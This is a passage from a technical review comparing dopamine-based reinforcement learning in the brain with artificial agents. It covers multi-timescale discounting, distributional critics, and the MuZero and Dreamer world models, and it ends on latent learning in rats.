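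### How TD theorists can reply

One could defend TD learning by giving neutral events some value. A new sound might be rewarding because it could carry useful information, and the sound that predicts it would then reduce the error. Costa and colleagues object that responses to A and C should then have grown during training, as responses to a cue for food do, but they shrank. A bonus that faded with familiarity could explain the shrinking, but it could not easily explain the effect of swapping B and D. The two sounds were equally familiar and neither had been rewarded, so replacing one with the other should not have changed the total value.

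Akam and Walton (2021), in *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, examine two other possibilities. The first is that dopamine neurons carry an error for a successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each future state from its present one, with later visits discounted. Each possible future state has its own TD error, and most of these errors have nothing to do with reward. The agent can calculate the value of its present state by multiplying the expected visits to each future state by the reward available there, then adding the results.

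The second possibility is that dopamine signals surprise in addition to the classical RPE. Dopamine would then increase learning about an unexpected sound, while other parts of the brain determined what had been wrong with the prediction. This could explain the exchange of partners, since the new pairing was surprising, and why stimulation restores learning. Costa and colleagues measured total dopamine release around each probe, which cannot distinguish a signal that something unexpected happened from a signal that B came instead of D. Stalnaker and colleagues found that groups of neurons carry the content of an error, which is evidence against a pure surprise signal, but researchers would have to show that the target regions use that content.

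Dudhabhate and Costa go further, arguing that no value-only extension of TD learning can account for learning without reinforcement. Costa led the preconditioning study, so in this review he is partly defending his own interpretation.

### Rewards, values and errors in artificial agents

Comparing the brain with AI agents helps to distinguish three things that discussions of dopamine often conflate: how many kinds of reward a learner receives, how many values it estimates and how many prediction errors it uses.

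| System | Rewards | Value estimates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard critic | One | One | One |
| Feature-specific errors | One | One, made of many parts | One for each part |
| Distributional critic | One | Many | One for each estimate |
| D1 and D2 values with a shared error | One | Two | One |
| Reward bases | Several | One for each reward | One for each reward |

Distributional critics raised scores across a set of 57 Atari video games by more than several other well-known improvements did. Agents with these critics usually still choose the action with the highest average predicted return, so the benefit probably comes from what the network learns by predicting the whole distribution. When researchers tried to reconstruct the screen of *Ms. Pac-Man* from a trained network's internal activity, they got much better pictures from a distributional agent than from an ordinary one.

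Some agents also use their policy network to learn auxiliary predictions, such as how the image on the screen will change. Errors in these predictions train the network even when there is no reward, so they are the closest engineering counterpart to dopamine's response to neutral sounds. The program uses each error to adjust the particular weights responsible for it. Whether dopamine could be that precise is a separate question about credit assignment.

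Other agents receive a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, and can change the balance between objectives without learning everything again. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence needs this. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. An agent can take only one action at a time, so it has to weigh its goals against one another, and a single number can express the result. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number discards information the agent may need, particularly when its priorities change or when it must not sacrifice one objective for another.

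Suppose an animal needs both food and water each day. Four units of each keep it healthy, while eight units of food and no water do not, but a reward that adds the two amounts would be 8 in both cases. A designer could fix this by setting the reward at the end of the day to the smaller of the two amounts. The state would then have to include how much the animal has eaten and drunk so far. This single reward defines the right goal, but it can still be a poor teaching signal because the learner has to work out from one number which of the two was lacking. A reward vector with separate entries for food and water supplies that information directly.

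Differences among dopamine neurons don't settle whether the brain uses one reward signal or many, because feature-specific and distributional errors can both be computed from a single reward signal. Reward bases, in which separate groups of neurons compute errors for different kinds of reward, would be better evidence against a single signal. To test for them, researchers could make an animal hungry at some times and thirsty at others, and check whether separate groups of dopamine neurons continue to track errors about food and water.

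## Discounting the future over several time horizons

A standard critic has a single discount factor, γ, which determines how much weight it gives to later rewards. People and other animals discount the future in a pattern that no single γ can produce. Recordings from mice and rats suggest that their dopamine systems use many discount factors at once, which could explain this pattern.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

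Standard TD learning discounts rewards exponentially, so a reward r that is t steps away is worth r × γᵗ. Each extra day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value, whether the reward is due tomorrow or next year.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted hyperbolically instead. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

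value = r / (1 + kt)

A larger k means steeper discounting. Suppose the noodle bar offers the office worker a free snack worth 6, or a free meal worth 10 if she waits one more day:

| Offer | Exponential, γ = 0.5 per day | Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day |
|---|---|---|
| Snack today | 6 | 6 |
| Meal tomorrow | 5 | 5 |
| Snack in 5 days | 0.19 | 1 |
| Meal in 6 days | 0.16 | 1.43 |

The exponential discounter prefers the snack in both cases, or the meal in both cases if γ = 0.9. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the meal when both are days away, but takes the snack once it is in front of her. This switch is called a preference reversal. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that only exponential discounting avoids it.

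### Why the curve might be hyperbolic

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that hyperbolic discounting can follow from uncertainty about risk. If a promised reward might disappear during the wait, its value should be multiplied by the probability that it survives. A known, constant risk gives exponential discounting. Suppose instead that the worker doesn't know whether the noodle bar's offers have a 50% or a 1% chance of being withdrawn each day, and thinks both equally likely. An offer then has a 74.5% chance of surviving the first day. If it survives five days, it is probably the safer kind, and its chance of surviving the sixth is about 97%. When the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving until time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic discount curve.

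This argument justifies the shape of the curve but not the reversal. If the offer still stood after five days, a worker who learned from that would lower her k from 1 to 1/6. The meal tomorrow would be worth 10/(1 + 1/6), or about 8.6, and she would still wait for it. The reversal happens only if she uses the original curve again each day.

### A hyperbola from many exponentials

A TD learner can't simply replace γ with a hyperbolic formula. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, point out that the result would depend on how the learner divides time into states. With k = 1, a ten-step wait treated as one state multiplies a reward by 1/11. If the learner divides the same wait into ten one-step states, it halves the reward ten times, leaving less than a thousandth.

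Their solution is to average many learners that each discount exponentially. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

because the integral of γᵗ is γᵗ⁺¹/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1) at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 0. Even five learners, with γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, come close over short delays:

| Delay (steps) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Average of all five | 1/(1 + t) |
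|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The average falls steeply at first because the estimates of learners with low discount factors quickly drop to near zero. At longer delays, nearly all the remaining value comes from learners with high discount factors, whose estimates fall slowly. Because value is a sum of discounted rewards, averaging the learners' values also gives the hyperbolic value of a series of rewards, provided that all the learners evaluate the same policy. Other values of k require a weighted average, with more weight on learners with high discount factors when k is smaller.

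Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested this idea in a simulated version of a standard animal experiment. The agent chose between a small reward and a large one, and the researchers adjusted the large reward's delay until the agent chose both equally often. If the small reward's delay increases by one second, the large reward's delay must also increase by one second for an exponential discounter to keep choosing both equally often. For a hyperbolic discounter, the large reward's delay must increase by one second multiplied by the ratio of the large reward to the small one, which is two seconds if the large reward is twice the small one. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic rule, although every learner inside it discounted exponentially.

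### Discount factors of single neurons

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for a similar spread of discount factors in the mouse VTA. In one task, eight mice smelled four odours, which were followed by water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds respectively. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay increased. Across 50 neurons, the estimated γ averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

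Exponential curves fitted the responses of single neurons better than hyperbolic ones. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it treated unexpected rewards as having zero delay. Masset and colleagues argue that this probably made the curves look hyperbolic, because dopamine neurons respond strongly to surprises.

In the other task, 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a fixed speed and received water 7.35 seconds after it started moving. Activity rose on average as the reward approached, but of 90 neurons, 53 ramped up significantly and 32 ramped down. Different discount factors can produce both patterns from the same values. In the earlier example, where value rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the errors grow from 0.8 to 1.6 to 3.2 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5 they are all zero, and with γ = 0.3 they are −0.4, −0.8 and −1.6.

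Masset and colleagues fitted one value curve to the whole population and a separate γ to each neuron. The average γ was 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23. A model in which each neuron had its own value estimate gave similar results.

Forty-three of the neurons were recorded in both tasks on the same day. The rank correlation between a neuron's two estimated discount factors was 0.45, so neurons with relatively high discount factors in one task tended to have relatively high ones in the other. This is good evidence that some of the variation comes from differences between the neurons themselves, since one estimate came from brief responses to odours and the other from slow ramps. But the correlation is moderate, so the task may also affect a neuron's discount factor, or the estimates may be noisy.

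### Separating size from timing

A critic with one discount factor cannot tell a small reward that is coming soon from a large one that is coming later. A second discount factor removes the ambiguity:

| Reward | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.9 | First value divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 after 1 step | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 after 3 steps | 1.25 | 7.29 | 0.17 |

Doubling a reward doubles its value under both discount factors, so the ratio of the two values depends only on the delay. For a delay of t steps the ratio is (0.5/0.9)ᵗ, so a ratio of 0.17 means a delay of three steps. Dividing 7.29, the value under the 0.9 discount factor, by 0.9³ gives the size of the reward, 10. If several rewards may come at different times, recovering the expected reward at each moment requires more discount factors. This calculation is a discrete form of the inverse Laplace transform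 and is sensitive to noise.

Masset and colleagues applied this calculation to the neurons' responses to the odours, without training a decoder to recognise the delays. It recovered the approximate time of the reward, but the prediction failed when they shuffled the neurons' identities. For the three longer delays, it was also more accurate than a model with a single discount factor. The population's responses therefore contain the timing information, but the experiment doesn't show that any brain area extracts it.

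The researchers also simulated an agent on a track of 15 states that learned values with one, two or three discount factors. A small network then used those values to answer four kinds of question:

- **When will the reward come, whatever its size?** The ratio between values gives the answer.
- **What is the hyperbolic value of the cue?** The network can combine several exponential values to calculate it.
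- **When will the reward come, if learning is incomplete?** With one discount factor, a low value could mean a distant reward or too few visits. The pattern across several discount factors still gives the delay if all the estimates start equal and learn at the same rate.
- **What is the cue's true value after a single run with small random rewards along the way?** If the main reward is close, a short horizon excludes much of the later noise. If it is far away, only a long horizon can detect it.

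Agents with several discount factors did better on these questions.

### Time and size in one code

The average reward expected at each moment still leaves out risk. The optimistic and pessimistic estimates of distributional learning can represent risk, but with a single discount factor γ, a small reward soon and a larger one later can produce the same estimates.

Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. In their theory, dopamine neurons differ in both patience and optimism, so the population can represent which sizes of reward are likely at which times. They trained mice with odours that predicted rewards of different sizes or delays. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six animals. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account from the Champalimaud Foundation,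 where most of the team work, the recorded neurons varied in both respects, and their combined activity predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour.

The neurons also became more sensitive to late rewards when rewards usually came late, but the differences between neurons remained. This adaptation is compatible with the correlation that Masset and colleagues found, which depends on the order of the neurons' discount factors and not on their exact values. The adaptation would be harder to reconcile with a fixed discount factor for each neuron.

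In simulations, agents with this map of time and size made better decisions when rewards or internal needs changed. A hungry agent could give more weight to small, early rewards, and a full one to large, late rewards, without relearning the values. Like reward bases, this would allow a form of revaluation without a full world model.

### A gradient across the striatum

If different dopamine neurons work over different time horizons, the regions that receive their signals may too. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. Five rats learned that different tones preceded a possible sugar pellet by 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. The tone for the shortest delay caused almost as much dopamine release as an unexpected pellet in the ventral striatum, but much less in the dorsolateral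 striatum. Discounting was steepest in the dorsolateral striatum, intermediate in the dorsomedial striatum and shallowest in the ventral striatum, with both exponential and hyperbolic fits.

Such a gradient would suit these regions, because the dorsolateral striatum contributes to brief movements that need immediate feedback, while the ventral striatum helps keep an animal working for a distant reward.

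A longer horizon can also slow learning. In another of the team's experiments, three tones predicted a pellet with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%, and dopamine in the ventral striatum was slow to respond differently to them. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a network of one actor and three critics with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. Over 1,000 seconds, a rat in this experiment could expect roughly 20 pellets whichever tone it heard, and even the best tone added less than one to that total. The difference between tones was easier to learn for the critic with the 10-second horizon, because most of the reward it predicted depended on the current tone.

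The gradient concerns relative horizons, and researchers have not agreed on a typical horizon. The two averages from Masset and colleagues imply that a reward loses half its value in about 1.2 or 0.8 seconds, while a discount factor of 0.9 per second, estimated in other work, implies 6.6 seconds. The differences may come from the delays that researchers choose, the part of the brain they record from, or the adaptation that Sousa and colleagues found. In the circuit that Campbell and colleagues studied, the balance between excitation and inhibition could set the discount factor.

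Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, that dopamine neurons in monkeys had longer horizons towards the lower, inner part of the midbrain than towards the upper, outer part. Their two example neurons had discount factors of 0.66 and 0, but these describe discounting over a series of trials, so they cannot be compared with discount factors per second.

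### Agents with several horizons

Fedus and colleagues built the averaging scheme into an artificial agent. They first tested it on a choice between paths, where longer paths had larger rewards but a hidden risk could end the journey at any step. The agent's hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors of at least 0.566. One of those agents, with γ tuned to 0.975, still chose the best path but misjudged the values of the other paths.

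They then added the scheme to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, and the new agent improved on the original in 14 of 19 games. Another version, which learned values over all the horizons but chose its actions using only one, did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning many predictions, which gives the network a richer description of the game, rather than from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions. The extra predictions did not always help, and they combined poorly with a method that replays the experiences with the largest errors.

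DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, learned a family of policies with different discount factors and amounts of exploration, and learned which to use. Many agents, including the standard versions of MuZero and Dreamer, still use a single discount factor for each task.

### Several horizons and changes of mind

Whether several horizons make behaviour inconsistent depends on how the brain combines them. Each of the five learners in the table chooses consistently between the snack and the meal. The two most patient always prefer the meal, and the other three always prefer the snack. If the brain averages their values, the snack is worth more when it is available today (6 to 5), but the meal is worth more when the snack is five days away (1.33 to 0.95). At that distance, the impatient learners value both options at almost nothing, so they barely affect the average. As the snack gets closer, their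 values grow and they outweigh the patient learners.

If each learner had one equal vote instead, the snack would win three to two at any distance, and the preference would never reverse. It also wouldn't reverse if one horizon always controlled the choice, as in the second Atari agent, and the others only improved what the network learned. An artificial agent that averaged its horizons, however, could abandon a long-term plan without having learned anything new.

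The recordings do not show which rule the brain uses. In Masset and colleagues' experiments, the discounting of individual neurons did not correlate with how the mice licked before the water arrived. But licking in anticipation is not a choice between rewards, so we can infer little about preference reversals from this result. Mohebi and colleagues leave open whether animals become impatient near a reward because regions with short horizons gain influence. Experimenters could test this by giving rats a choice between a small early reward and a large late one, and suppressing dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum as the small reward approaches. If that region drives the reversal, the rats should keep waiting for the large reward.

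## MuZero and Dreamer: two ways to learn a world model

MuZero and Dreamer each combine an actor and a critic with a learned world model. MuZero's model predicts only rewards, values and choices of action, while the model in a standard Dreamer agent also learns to reproduce the agent's observations. MuZero uses its model to search through possible futures before every action, whereas Dreamer uses its model to generate training experience and then acts without looking ahead.

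### MuZero's three networks

MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's programmers had supplied the rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a model that the agent learns from its own play. It consists of three neural networks:

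- The representation network, h, turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s₀ = h(observations).
- The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: r₁, s₁ = g(s₀, a₁).
- The prediction network, f, takes any hidden state and gives a policy and a value: p₁, v₁ = f(s₁). It therefore contains both the actor and the critic.

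The dynamics network can take its own output as its next input, so the model can predict several steps ahead from a single observation. Training does not require a hidden state to resemble the real situation or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

### How the search chooses an action

MuZero builds a tree of possible futures that starts from s₀. It runs 50 simulations for each decision in Atari games and 800 for each move in board games. Each simulation has three stages:

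1. MuZero follows the highest-scoring action at each point in the tree until it reaches one that it has not yet tried.
2. The dynamics network predicts the reward and hidden state that follow this action, and the prediction network gives a policy and a value for the new state.
3. MuZero adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and uses the total to update the average value of each action on the path.

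The score that guides the first stage is approximately

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(visits to all actions) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and P is the probability that the policy gives the action. In the full formula, the factor of 1.25 grows very slowly with the number of visits.

Suppose that an agent at the office worker's street door has a policy of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and that Q stays at 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right:

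| Visits so far (left, right) | Score for left | Score for right | Next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Left |
| 9, 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Left |
| 10, 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Right |

The search mostly explores actions that the policy favours, but it returns to rarely visited actions as visits to the others increase. After the simulations, MuZero picks a real action at random, with a higher probability for actions with more visits.

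### What MuZero's networks learn from

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of stored experience, encodes the first observation and runs the dynamics network forward for five steps, using the actions that it really took. It then compares its predictions with three targets:

| Prediction | Target in Atari games |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward that arrived |
| Value | The discounted rewards of the next ten steps, plus the search's discounted estimate of the value after them |
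| Policy | The share of visits that the search gave to each action |

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up these errors over the starting state and the five steps:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty for large weights

All three networks are trained together to reduce this loss. The value target works like a TD error extended over ten steps. The policy learns to imitate the search. If the policy gives left a probability of 0.8 and the search spends 60% of its visits there, training moves the policy towards 0.6. Unlike the actor in a standard actor-critic system, the policy does not need a prediction error, δ, to signal whether the last action turned out well.

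MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. The best earlier agent, which had no world model, scored 1,921%. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, MuZero scored zero. Until a reward arrives, all the reward targets are zero, so the model learns almost nothing about the game from them.

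### Dreamer's memory and description of the moment

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, presented the third version of Dreamer, called DreamerV3. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent's internal state has two parts: a memory, h, which summarises the past, and a description, z, of the present moment. At each step, the world model does the following:

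1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, description and action.
2. It predicts the new description from the memory alone.
3. An encoder then works out the actual description from the memory and the new image.
4. From h and z together, other networks reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

The description consists of categories drawn at random from learned probabilities, so the model can represent more than one possible future. The original MuZero predicts only one next state for each action. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) describes a later version, Stochastic MuZero, that can handle games of chance such as backgammon.

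Three losses train the model:

| Loss | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | Improves the image, the reward and the continuation forecast |
| Dynamics | 1 | Brings the prediction of z closer to the encoder's description |
| Representation | 0.1 | Makes the encoder's description easier to predict |

The last two losses use the KL divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. If the encoder is certain of a description that the prediction gave a 50% chance, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.7. If the prediction gave it a 1% chance, the gap is ln 100, or about 4.6. Dreamer ignores gaps below 1, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the losses by leaving out anything that was hard to predict.

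Reconstruction also protects against this because, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, it forces all the information about the image to pass through the model's internal state. But the model also has to learn details irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern on a wall.

### Training on imagined sequences

DreamerV3's actor and critic learn mainly from imagined sequences, which the world model generates. Each sequence starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for up to 16 steps.

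For each imagined state, Dreamer estimates the return by combining the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates of what will follow. The critic learns to predict this return. The actor learns from the difference:

advantage = estimated return − critic's value

The advantage plays the same role as δ in the standard actor-critic account. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the actor exploring. Like the distributional critics described earlier, the critic predicts a distribution of returns, but it learns a probability for each of many fixed return values instead of a set of optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

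The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward loses half its value only after about 230 steps. An imagined sequence covers a small part of that time, and the critic estimates the value of what comes after. Much longer sequences would depend less on the critic but more on the model, whose errors build up with each step. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) handles this trade-off by using two lengths. Its agent first runs the model for 20 steps to reach states that its current policy would visit, then runs it for five steps from those states to train the actor and critic. On a set of simulated movement tasks, the agent needed about as little real experience as the best comparable method and, on average, one-sixteenth of the computing time.

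DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, using the same settings for every task. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Hafner and colleagues report that it did so reliably, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) objects that it solves the diamond task only occasionally. Both claims may be true, because Hafner and colleagues counted how many trained agents ever found a diamond, and an agent that finds one once may still fail in most games.

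### Value equivalence and the two rooms

MuZero's kind of model has a formal justification, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) set out in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Take a policy and any function v that gives each state a number. The Bellman update of a state is the average, over everything that could happen next under that policy, of

r + γv(next)

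A Bellman update is the new estimate of a state's value in TD learning, averaged over the possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

A model that only has to work for a few policies and functions can therefore be much simpler than the world. Grimm and colleagues compared these value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, using small tasks such as catching a falling object. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be small.

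*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) then relaxed the requirement so that a model only has to give the correct value for each policy. Many imperfect models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and the best plan in any of those models is also the best plan in the real environment. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper limit on how far a model falls short of the requirement.

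Suppose the office worker eats in a food hall with two rooms, where the left room serves noodles and the right room serves soup. Each meal brings a reward of 10, and she goes back to her desk afterwards. With γ = 0.9, walking through either door is worth 9. A value-equivalent model may merge the two rooms into a single state, because no value depends on telling them apart. A reconstructive model has to keep them separate if they look different.

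Now suppose that the reward for noodles falls to 0:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values after the change | 0 | 9 |
| Separate rooms, once the model has learned the new reward | 0 | 9 |
| Merged rooms, after new visits to the left room only | 0 | 0 |
| Merged rooms, after equally many new visits to both | 4.5 | 4.5 |

No single reward prediction for the merged state can be correct for both doors. The agent first has to learn to tell the rooms apart again, and until then it either avoids good soup or has no reason to prefer one door to the other. The theory doesn't guarantee anything better, because the model was equivalent only for the old values, which were the same in both rooms.

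Value equivalence allows a model to merge the rooms but does not require it to. A real MuZero network might represent the rooms differently simply because their images differ. Even if it merges them, it still receives those images, so further training on the new rewards can separate the rooms.

### How accurate MuZero's model is

MuZero's training encourages value equivalence but doesn't guarantee it. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

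The predictions were very accurate for the agent's own behaviour over short horizons but less accurate over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps used in training. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits a model's use for finding better policies, because it may not predict that they are better.

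To find out how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues removed the critic from the search and estimated values by running the model forward with random actions. They then ran the search with and without guidance from the learned policy. Without guidance, the search worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the spacecraft task and *Breakout*. With guidance, it improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than with a perfect simulator, and it did not improve on the policy in *Breakout*.

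The policy in MuZero therefore seems not only to save time but also to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the score formula, an action with a low P needs a high Q to get many visits. He et al. suggest that the model may contribute mainly by helping the network represent values and policies, more than by discovering new plans.

Their tasks were small, and results in Go are more favourable. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet it played as well as a search that used a perfect simulator when both had up to ten seconds. But MuZero's search still used the learned policy and critic, so this result doesn't show that planning with the model would work well without them.

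### Predicting the next hidden state

MuZero's targets contain little information about each moment: one reward, one value and a probability for each action. An image contains far more, which matters when experience is scarce. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero from 2021 designed to learn from about two hours of play, therefore adds a self-supervised loss, so called because the agent's own observations supply the target:

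(encoding of the next observation − predicted next hidden state)²

For example, if the agent opens the left door, the model's predicted hidden state now has to match the encoding of the room the agent then sees, even if no reward arrives. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, reports much lower scores without this loss. The method also trains on slightly altered copies of the images, but removing the alterations made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from the prediction itself.

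This loss would not necessarily make the encoder distinguish the noodle room from the soup room. If the encoder gave both rooms the same hidden state, the model could predict that state perfectly. An encoder that gave every image the same hidden state would reduce this loss to zero, although the reward and value losses would then rise.

Several groups have moved Dreamer towards the same middle ground by removing image reconstruction, and they also face this problem. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps the rest of DreamerV3 unchanged and trains the model's internal state to match an encoding of the current image. It also trains different parts of the encoding to carry different information, which an encoding that never varied could not do. The change made the agent faster to train and more robust. It might also preserve a visible difference between two rooms that bring the same reward, but this isn't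 guaranteed.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) instead trains the model to predict the encoding of the next image from the history. The resulting agent did better than its rivals at tasks that require memory and navigation in three-dimensional rooms, and matched strong agents at controlling simulated bodies. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that the gains depended on predicting the next encoding and on the network that processes the history. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which also predicts internal representations, matched the standard Dreamer in *Crafter*, a simpler game similar to Minecraft.

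These results show that an agent can learn a useful world model without reconstructing its input. But each of these agents still has to predict or match something about its observations, so the results don't show that rewards and values alone are enough.

### Dreamer 4 and learning from video

The newest Dreamer still uses reconstruction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, with no practice in the real game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to collect diamonds this way, and it did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that used a hundred times as much data.

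Training has three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames and to reconstruct them, often with many patches of the image hidden. A second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The model gains new outputs, which learn to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings for a given task.
3. The researchers freeze the main network and train the actor and a new critic on imagined sequences.

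The first phase needs no rewards, and only a small part of the video needs a record of the player's actions. MuZero's model could learn almost nothing from such video, because all its targets are rewards, values and choices. Predicting what the agent sees has the practical advantage that the same knowledge of the game can later be used for many tasks.

In the third phase, a penalty discourages the actor from departing too far from the recorded players' behaviour. This may help for the same reason the policy helps MuZero's search, since the model is likely to be most accurate for actions it was trained on. The actor also learns only from the sign of the advantage, so an outcome slightly better than expected counts as much as one far better. In the standard account of dopamine, by contrast, a larger error produces a larger change.

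### Predicting reward from past rewards

The reward function is part of the environment, not of MuZero or Dreamer. Each agent trains a reward predictor on the rewards it has received or, in Dreamer 4, on those in the recordings it trains on. Dreamer's actor learns from imagined experience, in which all rewards come from this predictor.

When the reward function changes, the reward predictor at first keeps predicting roughly the old reward. Suppose a DreamerV3 agent has stored 100 visits to the noodle room, of which the first 90 earned a reward of 10 and the last 10 earned 0. A predictor that fits the average would still predict a reward of 9. Even if the agent's model of the rooms were perfect, imagined visits would continue to train the actor to go there.

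The agent would not need new visits if it could use a known formula to calculate reward from the predicted outcome. Kubo and colleagues note that one earlier method assumed a known reward function, though a reward predictor is usually easier to learn than a model of what happens next. With a formula that gave noodles 0 and soup 10, the predicted reward for the left room would change at once if the model still distinguished the rooms. A model that had merged them could not predict which meal to expect in each, so the formula could not be applied correctly. Dreamer's actor would still need further training before its behaviour changed, because it chooses actions without using the model to look ahead.

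## What kind of world model the cortex learns

The cortex might keep only what helps to predict rewards, values and choices, as MuZero's model does. Or it might model its input more fully, as Dreamer's does, including details that have never mattered. In the food hall, an agent that had merged the two rooms had trouble adapting once the noodles lost their value. An animal with the same kind of model should also have trouble when rewards change, and psychologists were testing animals this way long before MuZero or Dreamer existed.

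### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930), in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. Over the first ten days, the first group made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while the others improved only a little. After finding food just once, the third group made about as few errors as the first. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout but did not show it until they had a reason to.

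A purely value-equivalent learner would learn almost nothing from ten days without reward, just as MuZero learned almost nothing from its games of *Montezuma's Revenge*. It could treat the whole maze as one state, and would start learning the layout only when the food appeared. A reconstructive model would learn the layout from the first day, because each junction would give it something new to predict.

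A value-equivalent learner could still account for latent learning in two ways. The unfed rats improved slightly, so something in the maze, perhaps being lifted out at the end, may have rewarded them and given the way to the exit some value before any food was there. The rats might also have stored their raw experience and learned from it after the first meal, as an agent can retrain on old recordings. Latent learning therefore shows that rats keep information about places that have brought no food, but not that they keep it in a predictive model.

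A predictive model doesn't guarantee good exploration either. *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* tested Plan2Explore in a virtual labyrinth based on an animal experiment. This agent has a Dreamer-type world model and looks for experiences the model can't yet predict, but it explored far less efficiently than mice do.

### Devaluing one of two foods

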